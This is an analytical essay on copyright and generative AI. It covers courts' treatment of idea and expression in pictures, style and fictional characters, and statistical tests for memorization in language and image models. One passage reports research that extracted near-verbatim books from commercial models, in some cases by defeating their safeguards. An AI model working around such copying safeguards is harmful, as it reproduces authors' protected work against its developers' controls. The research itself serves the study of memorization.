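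Judge Kaplan of the Southern District of New York thought the distinction between idea and expression worked better for writing. Two authors can explain special relativity in different words, where the theory is the idea and the words are the expression. He concluded that the distinction "breaks down" in the visual arts.

This comparison is uneven because it sets a scientific explanation beside an artistic photograph. A poem would have been about as difficult as the photograph, and a wiring diagram about as easy as the physics. Sobel (2024), in *Elements of Style*, an article on copyright and image generators, accepts that the more literary a text is, the harder it is to separate its idea from its expression. Sobel also suggests that part of the trouble may lie with lawyers, who are trained in reading and writing. Art historians routinely analyze pictures using terms such as scale, line,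 tone and pictorial space.

Kaplan proposed looking instead at where a photograph's originality comes from. It can come from rendition, meaning the angle, light and other choices about how to show something. It can come from timing, as in a picture of a salmon that seems to be jumping into a bear's mouth. It can also come from creating the subject, as when the photographer arranges the scene. Rendition and timing give the photographer rights in the image but leave everyone else free to photograph the same subject. A photographer who created the scene may be able to stop others from recreating it, even in another medium. For example, the artist Jeff Koons infringed a photograph of a couple holding eight puppies by having a sculpture made of the same scene.

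Mannion's photograph was original in its rendition, because he chose the angle and lighting, and in the creation of its subject, because he told Garnett to wear simple clothes and as much jewellery as possible. Kaplan decided that a reasonable jury could find the billboard substantially similar to the photograph or not, so neither side could win without a trial.

### What courts remove from pictures

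The exclusions can still remove nearly everything from a visual work. The Ninth Circuit's *Satava v. Lowry* (2003) concerned sculptures, but its method applies equally to pictures. Richard Satava made lifelike glass jellyfish inside an outer layer of clear glass. Christopher Lowry made sculptures so similar that many people confused them with Satava's, and he admitted he had examined one of Satava's when a customer brought it in for repair. A trial judge ordered Lowry to stop, but the appeals court examined the sculpture feature by feature and reversed the order.

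Jellyfish have tentacles and rounded bells, many are brightly coloured, and they swim vertically, so Satava could not own any of those features. Clear glass is an obvious setting for a sea creature, and artists who encase sculptures in glass usually taper the outer layer. The court held that a combination of unprotected elements qualifies for copyright only if the elements are numerous enough and their selection and arrangement original enough. Satava's combination did not qualify because it was the normal way to make a glass jellyfish. He kept thin protection for details such as the curl of particular tendrils and the arrangement of certain hues.

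In *Folkens v. Wyland* (2018), the Ninth Circuit compared a pen-and-ink drawing of two dolphins crossing underwater with a later painting that showed the same thing. The court held that the artist who made the drawing could not claim copyright in that pose, because dolphins cross this way in nature.

Commercial convention can limit a photographer's choices almost as much as nature does. In the Ninth Circuit's *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits Inc* (2003), Joshua Ets-Hokin had photographed a blue vodka bottle for its maker, Skyy, which later hired two other photographers to photograph it. The court applied merger and scènes à faire because there are few ways to photograph a particular bottle for an advertisement, so Ets-Hokin had only thin protection. Skyy won because the later pictures had different lighting, angles, shadows and reflections.

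That same month, a federal judge in Chicago dismissed a similar claim, according to PDN's *The Trouble with Copycat Claims* (2003), an article in a photographers' trade magazine. Penny Gentieu claimed that the picture agency Getty Images had conspired with several London photographers to imitate her best-selling photographs of babies. The judge accused her of trying to claim a monopoly on baby photographs. People often ask image generators for pictures of this kind, and a claim over a newly generated picture of a bottle or baby would face the same objection.

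Jacobus Rentmeester had far more freedom than Ets-Hokin and still lost. In 1984 Rentmeester photographed the basketball player Michael Jordan for *Life* magazine. Jordan performed a leap based on ballet's grand jeté, in which the dancer's legs extend forward and back, towards a hoop that Rentmeester had planted on a grassy knoll. Nike paid $150 to borrow transparencies of the picture for a slide presentation, then hired its own photographer to take a similar one. The Ninth Circuit assumed that Nike had copied and compared the details:

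| What both photographs show | Rentmeester's version | Nike's version |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan in a ballet-like leap, ball in left hand | Limbs bent, giving a sense of forward movement | Limbs straight, giving a sense of upward movement |
| An outdoor setting with a single hoop | Grass in front, hoop apparently out of reach | No foreground, hoop within easy reach |
| A low camera angle against the sky | Cloudless blue sky, with the sun in view | Chicago skyline at dusk or dawn |
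| One main figure | Small and slightly left of centre | Centred and dominating the frame |

The court gave Rentmeester's photograph the broadest protection a photograph can get, because convention had dictated very few of his choices. To explain how protection varies, it used two examples from an earlier case: there are only so many ways to paint a red bouncy ball on a blank canvas, but "gazillions" of ways to make a film about an alien attack. It still dismissed the claim before trial, because everything in the left-hand column was a general concept and Nike's photographer had changed the details. The same reasoning defeated Rentmeester's claim over Nike's "Jumpman" logo, a black silhouette of Jordan from the Nike photograph.

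Judge John Owens agreed about the logo but thought it was too early to dismiss the claim over the photograph. His objection is reasonable, especially in light of *Mannion*, where the claim survived even though the Coors billboard showed a different man, with his head out of frame, in a reversed black-and-white image. The billboard did follow Mannion's lighting, angle and arrangement more closely than Nike had followed Rentmeester's, which may explain the different results. Those results would have been difficult to predict from a description of the pictures.

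Kogan (2019), a law professor who filed a brief when Rentmeester asked the Supreme Court to take the case, argued that "selection and arrangement" is the wrong standard for such an original photograph. The comparison with a directory seems strained, because Rentmeester invented the leap and put the hoop on the hill, while Rural found the names and telephone numbers of its subscribers. The main counterargument is that a body can take only so many positions. Owens compared the leap to John Travolta's dance pose in *Saturday Night Fever*, and worried that photographers would otherwise own human movements and even facial expressions.

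Apart from the pose and the setting, most of what courts filtered out in these cases existed before the artist depicted it, such as the anatomy of a jellyfish, the shape of a bottle, and Jordan's body. Hoehling could not claim copyright in the events of the *Hindenburg* disaster for much the same reason. Courts therefore filter out the subject of a realistic picture just as they filter out the events in a history, which suggests that part of the supposed difference between text and images is a difference between fact and invention.

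### Whether style is free to copy

In 2022 a Reddit user fine-tuned the image model Stable Diffusion on 32 illustrations by Hollie Mengert, who works in the animation industry. The resulting model produced pictures that looked like Mengert's work but had different compositions. People often respond to complaints about this sort of imitation by saying that nobody can copyright a style, a slogan that Sobel argues is at best meaningless and probably wrong.

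The word "style" can refer to a genre, to one artist's manner, or to the features of a single picture. Nobody owns a genre, and a court has rejected one claimant's attempt to own the anime style. A particular artist's style combines many choices about elements such as line, colour, detail and lettering. Each element may be free to use separately, but copyright can protect a sufficiently original combination of free elements, as the Ninth Circuit accepted even while ruling against Satava. Sobel sees no reason why such a combination should lose protection because people call it a style.

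Sobel also criticizes how courts decide which stylistic choices count. In *Franklin Mint v. National Wildlife Art Exchange* (1978), a painter assigned away the copyright in a picture of cardinals and later painted a similar one. The Third Circuit found no infringement, reasoning that a realistic painting of a bird has only weak protection because its expression is so close to its subject. It suggested that an Impressionist such as Monet would be harder to copy without infringing. But realism is also a style. Unlike the painted cardinals, real ones cast shadows and do not sit against a pure white background. Sobel explains that viewers have learned to look past the conventions of realistic painting, so the court treated those conventions as part of the bird.

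The best test of the argument is *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1987), decided by the Southern District of New York. Saul Steinberg's cover for the *New Yorker* of 29 March 1976 shows the world as a self-absorbed New Yorker might see it. Manhattan is large in the foreground, the rest of the United States is a dull rectangle across the Hudson River, and China, Japan and Russia are small shapes on the horizon. Columbia's poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* showed the view in the opposite direction, with the film's characters in front of different landmarks. The court rejected Columbia's defences, including parody, and ruled for Steinberg on copying without a trial.

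As Sobel recounts, the judge called style "one ingredient of 'expression'" and relied on the "sketchy, whimsical" manner of both pictures. The poster had similar buildings, windows, cars and signs, a similar handwritten font, little detail in the distance, and a horizon in the same colour and technique. The decision makes it hard to argue that stylistic similarity never counts.

*Steinberg* gives much less support to a claim based on style alone. The court also mentioned that the poster copied the picture's layout, a high view over the edge of Manhattan and across a river to a shrunken world. If Columbia had used Steinberg's lettering and sketchy lines to draw a Russian saxophonist asleep on a sofa, the style might have been just as recognizable, but the court would have had very little else to compare. Most of the pictures from the Mengert model are probably closer to this imaginary drawing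 than to Columbia's poster.

A claimant in that position would need to combine several works to show the style. In *Hayuk v. Starbucks* (2016), another judge in the same Manhattan court refused to allow this. Maya Hayuk, who paints overlapping shapes in many bright colours, claimed that a Starbucks advertising campaign had taken the overall look of several of her paintings. The judge required her to identify one painting that the advertisements resembled closely enough to infringe its copyright.

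Sobel replies that no appeals court has approved this rule in a binding opinion, and that the boundaries of a "work" are flexible anyway. Manet, for example, cut one large canvas into two paintings after critics attacked it. The example shows that works can be hard to count, but it does not explain why an artist should own whatever the pictures from a whole career have in common.

The strongest reason not to let anyone own a style is that many genres began as one person's style. If Georges Seurat had owned the practice of building a picture from small dots of colour, other pointillists would have needed a licence from him. Some styles also come close to being methods, which section 102(b) excludes from copyright. Piet Mondrian wrote down rules for the straight lines, right angles and primary colours of his mature paintings. Copyright would not protect the rules themselves, so anyone can follow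 them.

Foong (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models and Copyright Infringement*, warns against stretching the line between idea and expression to deal with AI. In 2025 many ChatGPT users turned their own photographs into pictures that imitated Studio Ghibli's hand-drawn films. Foong, writing mainly about Australian law, would address such imitation through rules based on unfair competition, which can deal directly with harm to artists' work and reputations. American courts have occasionally done something similar. In 1992 a New York court temporarily stopped sales of art that imitated a painter's "Women in Cafés" series. The court relied on trade dress, which protects a distinctive look that buyers associate with a product's source, though a later court took a different view.

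The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Sobel is describing what courts have done and acknowledges powerful arguments for narrower protection. Under current American law, a model's output is unlikely to infringe merely by imitating an artist's general style. The risk becomes serious when the output also follows the subject and layout of a particular picture.

### Why a new picture can copy an old character

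Courts are much more willing to combine works when the claim concerns a fictional character. The leading test comes from *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), in which the Ninth Circuit decided that the Batmobile, Batman's car, is a character with its own copyright protection. As Sobel sets out the test, a character must:

1. have physical as well as conceptual qualities;
2. be "sufficiently delineated" that people can recognize it as the same character each time it appears;
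3. be "especially distinctive" and have some unique expression, which rules out stock characters.

For copyright to protect a character, its traits have to stay consistent, but its appearance can change. The Batmobile qualified even though it looked different in the comic books, a television series and a film.

A claim over a character is very different from a claim over a photograph. Nike avoided infringement by changing the position of Michael Jordan's limbs, the background and the framing. Someone who made the same changes to a drawing of Batman would still have drawn Batman. The protected material is whatever stays recognizable from one picture to the next, so any number of new pictures could contain it. The claims differ because a photographer does not invent Jordan, whereas a cartoonist invents the whole figure, and others can find it only in the cartoonist's work or copies of it.

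The test can protect too much. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. American Honda* (1995), a court in California stopped Honda from broadcasting a commercial with a James Bond-like hero. Many of the similarities were general, such as a tuxedo, a dry sense of humour, a beautiful companion and a chase involving a grotesque villain. The copyright treatise *Nimmer on Copyright* objects that this reasoning could give one studio a monopoly on suave spies with gadgets, and Sobel also finds the decision unconvincing. A vaguely drawn character raises the same concern as an artist's style, because most of what stays the same from work to work is an idea.

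### The Snoopy problem

Character protection creates a difficulty for image models that the copyright scholar Matthew Sag named the "Snoopy problem" in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023). Snoopy is the white beagle in the comic strip *Peanuts*. If a training set contains thousands of captioned pictures of Snoopy, the pose and background will vary, but the black ears, large nose and rounded head will keep appearing alongside the name. Training rewards accurate predictions across all the pictures, so it strengthens the features they share. The model can then draw Snoopy repairing a motorcycle, even if no training picture shows that scene.

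Training a model to learn what many pictures have in common usually helps its developer avoid copyright trouble. Thousands of photographs of lighthouses share the general appearance of a lighthouse, which nobody owns. Thousands of drawings of Snoopy, however, share Snoopy's appearance, which is protected expression. The model can therefore reproduce protected expression without memorizing any one drawing. Deleting duplicate files from the training set would not solve this problem, because the drawings are all different.

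Sag, in a passage Sobel quotes, also pointed out that an owner who brings a character claim doesn't have to say which particular work the output resembles. Hayuk failed for lack of such a work. Not having to identify one is especially useful against a model trained on billions of pictures, and it helps explain why film studios built their suit against the image generator Midjourney around characters. Foong notes that Midjourney has produced film, game and cartoon characters in response to simple prompts.

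### Characters described only in words

Copyright can also protect written characters, but this protection is usually harder to establish. Under *Nichols*, it depends on how fully the author has developed the character. The Ninth Circuit once suggested a stricter test in *Warner Bros. v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1954), under which a character is protected only if it "constitutes the story being told". Warner had bought rights in Dashiell Hammett's novel *The Maltese Falcon*, but the court allowed Hammett to keep using the detective Sam Spade in other stories because Spade was only a means of telling this one.

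Some written characters qualify for protection. Sobel cites a 2014 decision in which the Seventh Circuit described Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson as distinctive from the start of Conan Doyle's stories. Conan Doyle had many pages to establish Holmes's habits, methods and way of speaking, whereas a cartoonist can fix a character's face, proportions and colours in one drawing. A novelist may mention a scar and grey eyes and leave the reader to imagine the rest, so two illustrators working from the same novel could draw quite different people.

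A drawing can also identify a character without a name. Most people who know *Peanuts* would recognize an unlabelled picture of Snoopy, but a paragraph about an unnamed detective who drinks and distrusts clients could describe Sam Spade or many other detectives. Readers often rely mainly on the name to identify a character in text, and copyright does not protect names under the short-phrases rule. A language model that uses a character's name in a new story has therefore not necessarily copied the character. The claimant still has to show that the story contains enough of the character's distinctive traits.

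Satava, Ets-Hokin and Rentmeester, whose claims did not involve a character, all lost to defendants who had made similar but new works. Their losses suggest that pictures aren't strong evidence of infringement just because they are pictures. Claims without a character can succeed, as they did over Steinberg's cover and the photograph of the puppies, but in both cases the defendant had closely followed one particular work.

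Characters can also support a claim against a piece of writing. In *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), a writer claimed that Sylvester Stallone had used his outline for a fourth *Rocky* film. The court ruled that the writer's own outline infringed because it used characters the earlier films had developed in great detail. It made no difference that the outline was text, though the infringement claim was probably stronger because audiences had already seen and heard the characters on screen.

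Image claims are therefore strong more because they involve characters than because they involve images, although drawing a character makes it much easier to satisfy the test in *Towle*. The best-known image claims are also not typical of pictures in general, because the companies with the most recognizable characters have the money and the motive to sue.

### What remains of the three picture samples

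Sample D was a generic knight on a hill at sunset, which the claimant compares with an earlier painting. A court would exclude the knight, the hill and the sunset as common subjects, and any standard armour as scènes à faire. A dark figure against a bright sky is also an old device, and the Ninth Circuit made the same point about Rentmeester's camera angle. Copyright would still protect the painter's particular arrangement of these elements, along with any unusual armour, colours or brushwork. If the output shares only the general scene, it contains none of this protected expression. Broad protection for the painting would not change this, since Rentmeester's claim failed even though his photograph had broad protection.

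A writer could copy the stock sentence in sample A exactly and probably take nothing protected, but exactly copying the whole of its picture counterpart, painting D, would almost certainly infringe. Even a conventional painting of an ordinary subject contains many small choices. The medium matters in this respect, although the difference may arise simply because a painting is a larger work than a sentence. A conventional short story about a knight might be a fairer comparison.

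Much more remains of sample E, the famous cartoon character in a new pose. A court would remove the character's name, the general idea of a talking animal, ordinary clothes or props, and features from any early version whose copyright has expired, such as the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse. The new pose and background came from the model or the user, so they are not part of the claim. The combination of face, proportions, colours and other traits that makes the character recognizable would remain, and in most cases that is nearly the whole figure.

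For sample F, the near-duplicate of a stock photograph, the result depends less on filtering. The photographer does not own the subject, and the lighting and composition may not be unusual. If the photograph is a standard product shot, its protection is thin, but even thin protection would cover a near-duplicate, which repeats the framing, shadows and reflections together. Skyy won because its photographers had taken new pictures of the bottle. The company would have had a much weaker defence if it had used a model that reproduced one of Ets-Hokin's photographs.

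## Testing whether a model copied a work or produced something common

A claimant whose protected expression appears in a model's output still has to prove copying in fact. Direct evidence is rare, so courts usually infer copying from similarity and access. Access means the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the earlier work (Cohen, 2025, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*).

Access to a work is weaker evidence of copying for a generative model than for a human author. A human author has seen a tiny share of all published works, so having seen a particular one is meaningful evidence. A large model's training data may contain the claimant's work and thousands of similar ones, so proof of access does little to show which of them the output came from. Researchers have developed better tests, mostly for language models.

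### Why a match is not enough

If a model produces a sentence from a novel, the sentence may come from the novel or from another document that quotes it. It may also be common enough for the model to produce without the novel, or the user may have put it in the prompt.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately flawed test to show how misleading a match can be. They gave OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and told it to repeat them word for word. It repeated 70.1% exactly. When they gave it the openings of 3,000 entries dated after its training had ended, it repeated 70.6%. Without the second test, someone could have reported that the model "reproduced" 70% of its training examples.

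One published method for detecting memorization searches for a string of tokens that makes a model produce a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. Using a slightly relaxed version, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They also got it to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Llama 2 was trained. The search had put several of Brunson's words into the prompt. Llama 2 may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method cannot show that, because it also worked on a sentence the model could not have memorized.

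### The probability of a passage

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens:

P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second given the prompt and the first token, and so on. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the probability of a passage without waiting for the model to produce it. They run the known text through the model once and multiply the probabilities of each token in the text.

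Small differences between tokens become very large over a passage:

| Probability of each token | 50 tokens (about 37 words) | 400 tokens (about 300 words) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61, or three tries in five | 0.018, or one try in 56 |
| 0.90 | 0.005, or one try in 194 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0.50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹²¹ |

In ordinary prose, a writer often has several reasonable choices for the next word. A model that gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a 90% probability is therefore doing something unusual, even though it would produce the whole passage only once in 194 tries. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found a place in *The Great Gatsby* where one Llama model, given the preceding words, would produce the next 50 tokens verbatim about 35% of the time.

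A cliché also scores high, because many writers have used the same words. Suppose a model has written "She let out a breath she didn't" and gives each of the next five words, "know she had been holding", a probability of 0.9. It would finish the sentence with those words 59% of the time (0.9⁵), whether or not the claimant's novel was in its training data. The calculation measures how predictable a passage is to the model, and memorization is only one possible reason for a high score.

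### Comparing with a model that never saw the work

One way to tell memorized text from common phrasing is to test the same passage on a model that never saw the work. Both models should assign a high probability to a cliché, but only the model trained on the work should assign a high probability to a memorized passage.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested this with *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book by the American writer Ta-Nehisi Coates. Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models on the book, and the larger one could reproduce much of it. Microsoft had not trained its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, and Phi 4 scored high in only four small areas of the book. These appeared to be famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Phi 4 had presumably learned them from other sources.

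The comparison removes quotations that Coates doesn't own, but it could also remove some that a claimant does own. The same researchers found that several models had memorized well-known passages from Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*, which are widely duplicated online. A model that wasn't trained on the book might still have learned these passages from a website quoting them, which would still be copying Morrison's expression. A high score in both models therefore does not clear the developer unless the words were common independently of the claimant's work.

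It is usually too expensive to train a second large model without one particular book, and existing models differ in many other ways. Researchers can instead keep the model and change the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 similar ones from entries dated after training. They supplied 50 tokens of each and checked whether the model's most likely continuation matched the original exactly:

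| Length of continuation | Exact matches, training text | False-positive rate from unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

A 50-token test finds fewer matches than a 10-token test, but they are much better evidence of memorization. At 10 tokens, the rate for unseen text was about 24% of the rate for training text, so the model would have achieved roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization by prediction alone. At 50 tokens, the false-positive rate was almost zero, and even that came from a passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

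The researchers also turned the comparison into a formal test. They score a suspected passage and *N* similar passages that the model never saw, then count how many of the unseen passages score at least as high as the suspected one. If that number is *m*, the result is (1 + *m*)/(*N* + 1). With 99 unseen passages and none scoring as high, the result is 1/100, which means that an unseen passage of the same kind would score that high at most 1% of the time. People in court could easily misread this as a 99% chance that the model memorized the passage.

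The number of passages tested also matters. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages when a new one starts every ten characters. If someone tested all of them at a 1% false-positive rate, about 270 could be flagged as copied even if the model had never seen the book. An expert who then showed a jury only the ten strongest matches would be giving it very weak evidence.

### Turning the comparison into a guarantee

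In 2023, Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed near access-freeness, a formal version of the comparison with a model that never saw the work. Their aim was to guarantee that a model would not infringe, rather than to prove that it had. Cohen sets out the definition. For each copyrighted work, there has to be a "safe" model trained without access to it. The deployed model is near access-free if, for every prompt and every output it can produce:

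log₂ [P(output from the deployed model) / P(output from the safe model)] ≤ k

The deployed model is then never more than 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to produce something substantially similar to the work. Suppose k is 10 and the safe model has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of producing such an output. The deployed model's chance is at most about 10⁻¹⁷, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The limit has no effect on a cliché that the safe model produces half the time.

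A developer can build such a model by dividing the training works into two sets, training a model on each, and combining the two so that the result favours outputs that are likely under both. A work that appears in only one set cannot influence the other model. The method fails for popular works because quotations, reviews and pirated copies of them will probably appear in both sets. Several critics have pointed out that removing all of these from a modern training set is unrealistic.

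Cohen proves that the definition can permit verbatim copying even when the safe models really are safe. A user can ask many questions, get a few bits of a work from each answer without exceeding the limit, and then combine them. Cohen also shows that a model built with the main method can output a whole work from a prompt containing only its unprotected ideas, if the training algorithm is poorly chosen. These are worst cases, and Cohen accepts that the approach may still be useful in practice.

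There is also a legal objection, which Cohen attributes to Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann. A defendant who copied from the claimant can't escape liability by showing that the same material was available elsewhere. The comparison shows whether a model could have produced a passage without the claimant's copy, but copying in fact depends on where the model got the passage. These two questions have the same answer when the passage appears only in the claimant's book, but they may have different answers when it also appears on a thousand fan sites.

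Cohen's alternative deals with the fan sites by removing every training item that derives from the protected work before making the comparison. It protects users who would have been unlikely to copy the work with those items removed. This definition is closer to the legal idea of independent creation, but somebody has to work out which items derive from which works.

### How much of a book a model can memorize

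Many older studies reported how much of its training data a model memorized on average. This average is of limited use in a copying claim, which concerns a particular work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore tested 200 books individually on 14 models with publicly available weights. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training.

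They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens, and calculated the probability of the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Then they calculated how much of the book these passages covered. The results for two books were very different:

| Model | Book | Share covered by passages with a probability of at least 1% | Share covered at 50% or more |
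|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages sampled from Books3 as a whole, but nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. It had memorized far less of most of the 200 books, including *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The researchers also regenerated a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page *Harry Potter* book from a few words of its first line, which they describe as an extreme case.

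Failure to extract a book is weak evidence that the model did not memorize it. Tests using 50 tokens of context extracted about 12.5% of *Beloved*, but tests using 800 tokens extracted nearly 80%. Longer context did not have the same effect on unseen text. Tests of the Llama models on books published in 2025, after training had ended, extracted only boilerplate such as copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of these novels, no other passage came within ten orders of magnitude of the 0.1% threshold for success.

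That result suggested the threshold was far too strict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later set a separate threshold for each book, using a newer book by the same author. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, they used his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. A passage from the older book counted as memorized only if it scored higher than everything in the newer one, apart from quotations the model could have seen before. The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B fell between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*.

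A passage can be good evidence of memorization even if no user will ever see it. If a model has a 10⁻²¹ chance of producing a passage on each attempt, someone making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be 95% sure of getting it. The researchers estimated that a user could extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts. Memorized text that is harder to extract matters mainly to the separate dispute over whether the model's weights are themselves a copy.

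Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, 2026) object that extraction tests usually rely on prior knowledge of the work. To get passages from *The Great Gatsby*, for instance, researchers supplied other passages from the book. The comparison with unseen books answers part of this objection, since the researchers supplied the same amount of text from those books and got almost nothing back. But it does not show that an ordinary user would obtain the passages.

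### Why five matching words prove little

Liu et al. (2026) reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuned versions of commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the measurement behind this figure is invalid. Cooper wrote the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using Liu et al.'s paper in court.

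Liu and colleagues divided each book into excerpts and generated 100 outputs for each one. A book with 300 excerpts would have 30,000 outputs, roughly 100 times as much text as the book itself. They then counted every run of five or more matching words, wherever it appeared in the book. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could count towards the total even if the model had been writing about a different scene. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which could reveal some of the wording. The researchers removed five-word overlaps with the prompts, but a summary can make the model more likely to produce a phrase even if the summary doesn't contain it.

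Researchers in this field normally require at least 50 matching tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper does not dispute that the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were genuine. But the coverage figure combines them with matches that could be coincidences. Liu and colleagues did not run the same test on books the models had never seen, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 85–90% would remain once coincidental matches were removed.

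Copyright and tests for memorization both give short phrases little weight, but the tests do so only because such phrases are easy to predict. A short but very strange phrase could therefore be good evidence of where an output came from, even if copyright does not protect it. The fictitious listings in *Feist* likewise proved copying even though Rural could not own them. Thirty-seven words is a rule of thumb for proving copying, so a shorter passage may still be protected even if this kind of test cannot show that the model copied it.

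Courts are starting to face disputes over such evidence. In August 2026, authors proposing a class action asked a federal judge in California to admit an expert's opinion that a model had memorized their works and styles (Mealey's, *Authors*, 2026). The expert had used another language model for testing. Using a second model isn't necessarily a flaw, but it can misclassify a common phrase as copied, just as a person can, so it also needs testing on works that weren't in the first model's training data.

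### Commercial models and the count of 24

Outside researchers usually cannot inspect the weights of commercial models, and developers add safeguards to prevent copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, still extracted long, nearly verbatim portions of books from several commercial models released in 2025. Only some models produced the text without any attempt to defeat their safeguards, and extraction sometimes failed altogether. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, treat these results as evidence that the problem extends beyond models with public weights.

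OpenAI's evidence concerns ordinary use. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks AI copyright cases, describes a brief OpenAI filed on 23 October 2026 in the lawsuits brought by the *New York Times* and other news publishers. OpenAI said its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in every 833,000 conversations. It also said the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates.

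The publishers filed their own brief on the same day. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that it relies on other grounds. The publishers argue that OpenAI copied whole articles for training and for use in live answers, and that both uses served the same purpose as the originals, delivering news to readers. If they are right, OpenAI could be liable even if ChatGPT almost never repeated an article. The court has not ruled on the motions.

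The count of 24 can be reconciled with the book experiments because the rate of copying in ordinary use depends both on how often users enter a prompt that could lead to a copied passage and on how likely the model is to then produce it. Suppose that one conversation in a million includes the opening of a memorized article, and that the model continues it word for word half the time. Copying would then occur in one conversation in two million, even though the model had memorized the article very well.

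Most of the 20 million conversations probably weren't about a publisher's articles, so copying was never likely in many of them. Counting only conversations in which users asked about news might be a fairer measure of the risk to publishers. The total also depends on how long a match had to be and whether the expert counted close paraphrases. Still, the figure is useful evidence against the claim that ChatGPT routinely produces copies. At the same rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 instances, and whether that is a lot depends on what they reproduced.

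### Why pictures need different tests

A diffusion model has no token probabilities for researchers to multiply, and its copies seldom match the original pixel for pixel.

Some of this difference comes from the type of model rather than the medium. Image generators that predict tokens assign probabilities to them, so researchers could calculate the probability of a particular sequence. But many different sequences would look the same to a viewer, and the calculation would have to include all of them. A text has far fewer variants that a reader could not tell apart.

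Researchers usually rely on similarity scores instead. A separate neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its visual features. The usual score is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction, so their score is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers. The score depends heavily on which features the network learned to detect. CLIP, a popular choice, was trained to match pictures with captions, so it may give a high score to two unrelated paintings of a knight at sunset.

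In 2023, Carlini and colleagues and Somepalli and colleagues showed that diffusion models can memorize training pictures and reproduce them. Haviv and colleagues recount that the near-duplicates repeated a photograph's pose, lighting, background and framing. Both teams set the similarity threshold high enough that viewers could not easily tell the pictures apart.

Copying is harder to detect when it involves only part of a picture. In *On Copyright Risks of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Teoh and colleagues (2023) compared selected regions of generated pictures with regions that people had marked in existing ones, and treated a score above 0.85 as substantial similarity. No court has adopted that number, and a score cannot show whether the shared region contains a distinctive face or a standard pair of boots. A comparison with pictures the model never saw would help here too, because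 if unrelated pictures of boots often score 0.86, that score does not show copying.

Researchers can also run the same prompt many times. Each run starts from different noise, so it should normally produce a different picture. If the runs keep producing almost the same picture, the model has probably memorized it. This is the nearest equivalent to finding that a language model gives one continuation an unusually high probability.

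*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews several signs of memorization that can be found inside a model. One is that the prompt changes the model's estimate of the noise by an unusually large amount. Another is that almost any small change to the picture makes it much less likely under the model. The paper also notes that local memorization, which affects only part of a picture, is harder to detect and prevent than memorization of the whole.

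*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) uses sudden spikes in the connections between individual words in a prompt and areas of the picture to find the words that trigger a memorized image. It covers both verbatim memorization and template memorization, in which a model repeats a fixed layout while other details change.

Template memorization shows why a technical finding that a model memorized training data doesn't settle a copying claim. Haviv and colleagues cite work that found models had memorized a mannequin used to display T-shirts and standard shop pictures of computer screens. The models copied these from their training data in the ordinary sense. But if the layout is just how shops photograph T-shirts, there may be nothing left for the claimant to own once the common elements are filtered out.

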